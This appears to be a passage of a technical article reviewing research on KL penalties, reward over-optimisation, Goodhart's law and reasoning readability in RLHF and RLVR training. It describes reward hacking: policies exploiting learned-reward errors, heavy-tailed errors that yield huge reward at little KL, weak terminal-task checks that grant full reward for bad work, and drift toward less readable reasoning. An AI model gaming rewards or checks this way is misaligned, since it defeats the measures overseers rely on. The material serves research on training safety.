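| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of the maximum gain, reinforcement learning | Share of the maximum gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
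| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |

If the formula holds, stopping reinforcement learning at a quarter of the ideal KL loses 15% of the possible gain, while continuing to four times the ideal loses 39%. A moderately tight limit therefore loses fairly little of the gain. The top row is the least reliable because the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero drift and probably fails near there.

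Reinforcement learning and best-of-n reach their peaks at very different KL values. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. A safe KL for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less, as gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

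Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the reward can't explain the decline, because more optimisation never makes quality worse when the errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier example.

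### A penalty that works like early stopping

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, where its gold reward matched that of an unpenalised run at the same KL. The penalty therefore affected gold reward much as stopping early would.

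The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. That fits the theory, since the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL. But the gold reward did not measurably improve, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The test used one size of policy and reward model, and the researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

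If the result holds more widely, choosing β and choosing when to stop training are two ways of picking a point on the same curve. Early stopping has the practical advantage that a developer can test checkpoints from a single run and pick the best.

Collecting new labels during training changes the curve. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of splitting training into k rounds and fitting a new reward model to fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the gold reward increases by βd ln k, which multiplies the maximum gain by k and the KL at the peak by k². They note that this can't continue for large k, but it shows why a limit suited to an old reward model may be too strict for a new one. Bai and colleagues tested fresh labels by training two policies with equal amounts of comparison data. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose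 data included responses from recent policies.

### How much drift the data can support

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their simplified model, rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. With a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

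σ √(2 min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

When K is the smaller term, the KL budget limits the gain, and loosening it would help. When the data term is smaller, there isn't enough preference data to make further drift worthwhile. The data term grows very slowly, by only about 2.3 nats for a tenfold increase in comparisons. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by 37%.

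In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A fit to ln M did almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment supports slow growth more clearly than it supports the exact formula. Fits to M or its square root were much worse.

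The bound isn't a suitable KL target for ordinary RLHF, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Those methods need much less KL than reinforcement learning does for the same gain in reward. The paper's theory explains why gains level off but not why they fall, because the proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. Optimising such an estimate further never lowers the expected true reward.

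### When a small KL allows a huge reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward has extreme errors. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They model the measured reward as true utility plus an error, and the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

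Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model except that, with probability 10/t, it gives a response whose measured reward exceeds t. These responses add about 10 points to the average reward whatever t is. The last two columns show the KL if the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
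|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same extra reward with almost no KL divergence by exploiting the reward model less often but more severely. If those rewards come from errors, the policy is no more useful than the reference model. With the light tail, the required KL divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit.

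The researchers looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7B model's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The 7B model's results for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the 7B model's average reward by about 0.02 and increase KL divergence by 13.35 nats, so it would be a very inefficient way to exploit the model.

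These results suggest light-tailed errors, but random samples give little evidence about very rare responses, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light-tailed errors alone don't make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. They favour the explanation that errors depend on utility, so that the responses the reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

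The theorem shows that harmful low-KL policies exist, not that training will find them. Bounding the reward rules out these policies, because no single response can then have an enormous score. But bounding can also introduce errors. For instance, if a trading agent's penalties are capped, it may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Over-optimising a correct reward

Pass-or-fail rewards avoid this failure, but a model can still train too long on them. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. The share of correct answers in training kept rising, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose and then fell. The checker applied the same standard to both, so the model had probably learned patterns that worked on the training problems but didn't carry over to new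 ones.

In one experiment, training resumed from the checkpoint with the best AIME score, with that checkpoint as the reference model and different penalty strengths (β). Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. With a β of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then collapsed. A β of 1 prevented the collapse, but the model stopped improving. When the original pretrained model was the reference instead, accuracy deteriorated quickly.

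Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the direction of the penalty, since reverse KL does little to stop a policy from losing good solutions that the reference model uses. Consistent with this, increasing β reduced reverse KL much more than forward KL. At a β of 1, the penalty limited useful changes as strongly as harmful ones, which would explain the stagnation.

The direction of the KL penalty can't be the whole explanation, though. Their main runs used the k3 estimator in the loss, and its expected gradient is that of forward KL, as shown earlier. Runs with k2, which has the reverse-KL gradient, gave similar results. A problem common to both estimators seems more likely. The training code estimates either penalty from the policy's own responses, so once the policy has almost stopped using a solution, few batches contain any evidence that it is disappearing.

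ARMOR addresses that problem by putting one correct response from the reference model into each group of training responses. It then treats the data as coming from a mixture of the policy and the reference, α × policy + (1 − α) × reference, and applies PPO-style clipping to the mixture. This loosens the limit on each update for tokens that are more probable under the reference than under the policy. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 under the policy and 0.30 under the reference, with an α of 0.9. Ordinary clipping at 20% stops rewarding increases beyond 0.012, while ARMOR rewards them up to about 0.019. In the same Qwen setting, accuracy kept improving where the DAPO run had declined. ARMOR doesn't hold the policy to a fixed distance from its starting point, and it can reset the reference to the current policy at intervals.

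### Does higher reward require less readable reasoning?

A reward for correct final answers does not depend on how clear the reasoning is. Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this creates an unavoidable conflict between performance and readable reasoning. If they are right, limiting drift would lower the performance of the models whose reasoning people most need to check.

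They define language drift as KL(human || model), where "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt. Theirs is a forward KL, measured from human language and not from a reference model. They prove three theorems, using the assumption that people give every possible response some probability, however small:

1. RLVR allows unlimited language drift. A model can move towards the least human-like reasoning possible, and its expected reward won't fall as long as it gives the right answers.
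2. SFT allows only a finite amount of drift, because the loss also covers the reasoning in the training examples.
3. For any limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

The bound on SFT may be too large to matter in practice. It depends on the largest ratio, over all possible responses, of a response's probability under the human distribution to its probability under the training data. For long responses, that ratio can be extremely large.

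Their claim about performance rests on the third theorem, whose proof depends on the direction of the KL. The policy with the highest reward never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so the forward KL from people to that policy is infinite. Any finite limit on this KL therefore excludes the best policy, and moving slightly closer to that policy always raises the reward.

This can happen without any loss of readability. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. Imagine a model that answers correctly more often, but takes its reasoning for each answer from what people write when they reach that answer. All its reasoning is ordinary human reasoning, yet its language drift grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%:

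| Correct answers | KL(human || model), in nats | KL(model || human), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% | 2.09 | 0.50 |
| 99.9999% | 4.85 | 0.51 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.51 |

If drift were measured in the other direction, a limit of 0.52 nats would allow perfect accuracy on this question. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much readability a model loses in reaching a given reward, or whether it loses any.

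Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a task people usually fail, a model that kept typical human reasoning would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, which would change what that reasoning means. But the model could instead reason like the few people who succeed. When nobody can solve the problem, the model does need new reasoning, but that reasoning can still be in plain language. Sullivan and Koller also say they haven't established how steeply drift must rise with reward, and they didn't test the third theorem experimentally.

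The experiments compare RLVR with SFT on GSM8K for three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. To measure readability, the researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three small chat models predict the final answer without seeing the question. For reasoning from Llama and Gemma, the chat models did worse after RLVR than after SFT, even between checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

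Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was for each model. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its later gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could solve very few, so they had to learn new behaviour. That explanation is plausible, but Qwen is the only example of a model that started with this ability. SFT also trained the models directly on written solutions, which may have made their reasoning easier for the readers to follow.

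The RLVR runs used DAPO, so they had no reference penalty. They show that readability can suffer without one, but not whether a penalty would have preserved it or how much it would have reduced accuracy. Sullivan and Koller cite a more direct example. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 found that discouraging mixed languages made its reasoning more readable but reduced performance. This is evidence of a performance loss in one system, and we can't derive the size of that loss from the theorem.

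### Current recipes

Several recent recipes for reasoning models have dropped the reference penalty or made it very weak. DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001, according to Huang, Wu and colleagues. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a penalty that small would cancel the reward only if the response became about 10⁴³⁴ times as likely as it was under the reference model.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, states that its developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Most rewards at that stage were pass-or-fail judgements on mathematics, science and code. The report describes this change specifically for the reasoning stage, so it isn't evidence that a penalty is unnecessary when the reward is learned from preferences. The Kimi recipes mentioned earlier also omit a reference penalty.

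GLM-5's developers did find that training on one objective after another wore away earlier skills. Their final stage uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. The model generates a response, and training replaces the usual measure of success with

ln [teacher(token) / policy(token)]

This is the k1 estimator with its sign reversed, so the final stage reduces the reverse KL from the policy to its teachers. The recipe lets the model drift freely while it learns to reason, then later pulls it back towards earlier versions of itself, using prompts from each teacher's training.

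In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. They used DPPO, the method described earlier for limiting each update. To make training more stable, they also kept the output layer in 32-bit precision and sampled 32 responses per prompt. Qwen 3.5 9B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%.

They used a form of early stopping because some datasets led to collapse later in training. They tested each run every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint that did best on a related benchmark.

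When a paper reports that training collapses without a KL penalty, the penalty may not involve the original model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed on tasks with rare rewards when the KL term was missing. That term measured drift from the policy that had generated the current batch, so it limited the size of each update but not the total distance from a reference model.

### Learned and checkable rewards

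The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for a reference penalty in RLHF, which is that a policy may exploit errors in a learned reward. Some control on drift is therefore valuable, whether through a penalty, early stopping or new labels. GLM-5's developers also use learned rewards for general conversation, but they combine them with fixed rules and written evaluations by other models because learned scores are easier to exploit.

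A reliable checker makes few reward errors, even on unfamiliar solutions, so penalizing drift from the reference model offers little protection. A strong penalty can also block the improvement that training is meant to produce, because the checker's reward is usually bounded and the best solution may be one the reference model almost never gives.

But some automatic checks are unreliable. Before training, Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review their terminal tasks. It flagged 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer. They used the same model to repair the tasks and discarded those it couldn't fix. Without repairs, a policy could receive full reward for bad work, much as it can with a flawed reward model. A KL penalty might delay that but wouldn't fix the checks.

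Even a perfect checker doesn't measure a model's other abilities. Dymetman notes that with β set to zero, the objective contains no reference to the original model, which allows catastrophic forgetting. On-policy training often causes little forgetting anyway. When it does cause forgetting, replay or distillation can target the lost skill without hindering improvements on the training prompts, whereas a penalty hinders them.
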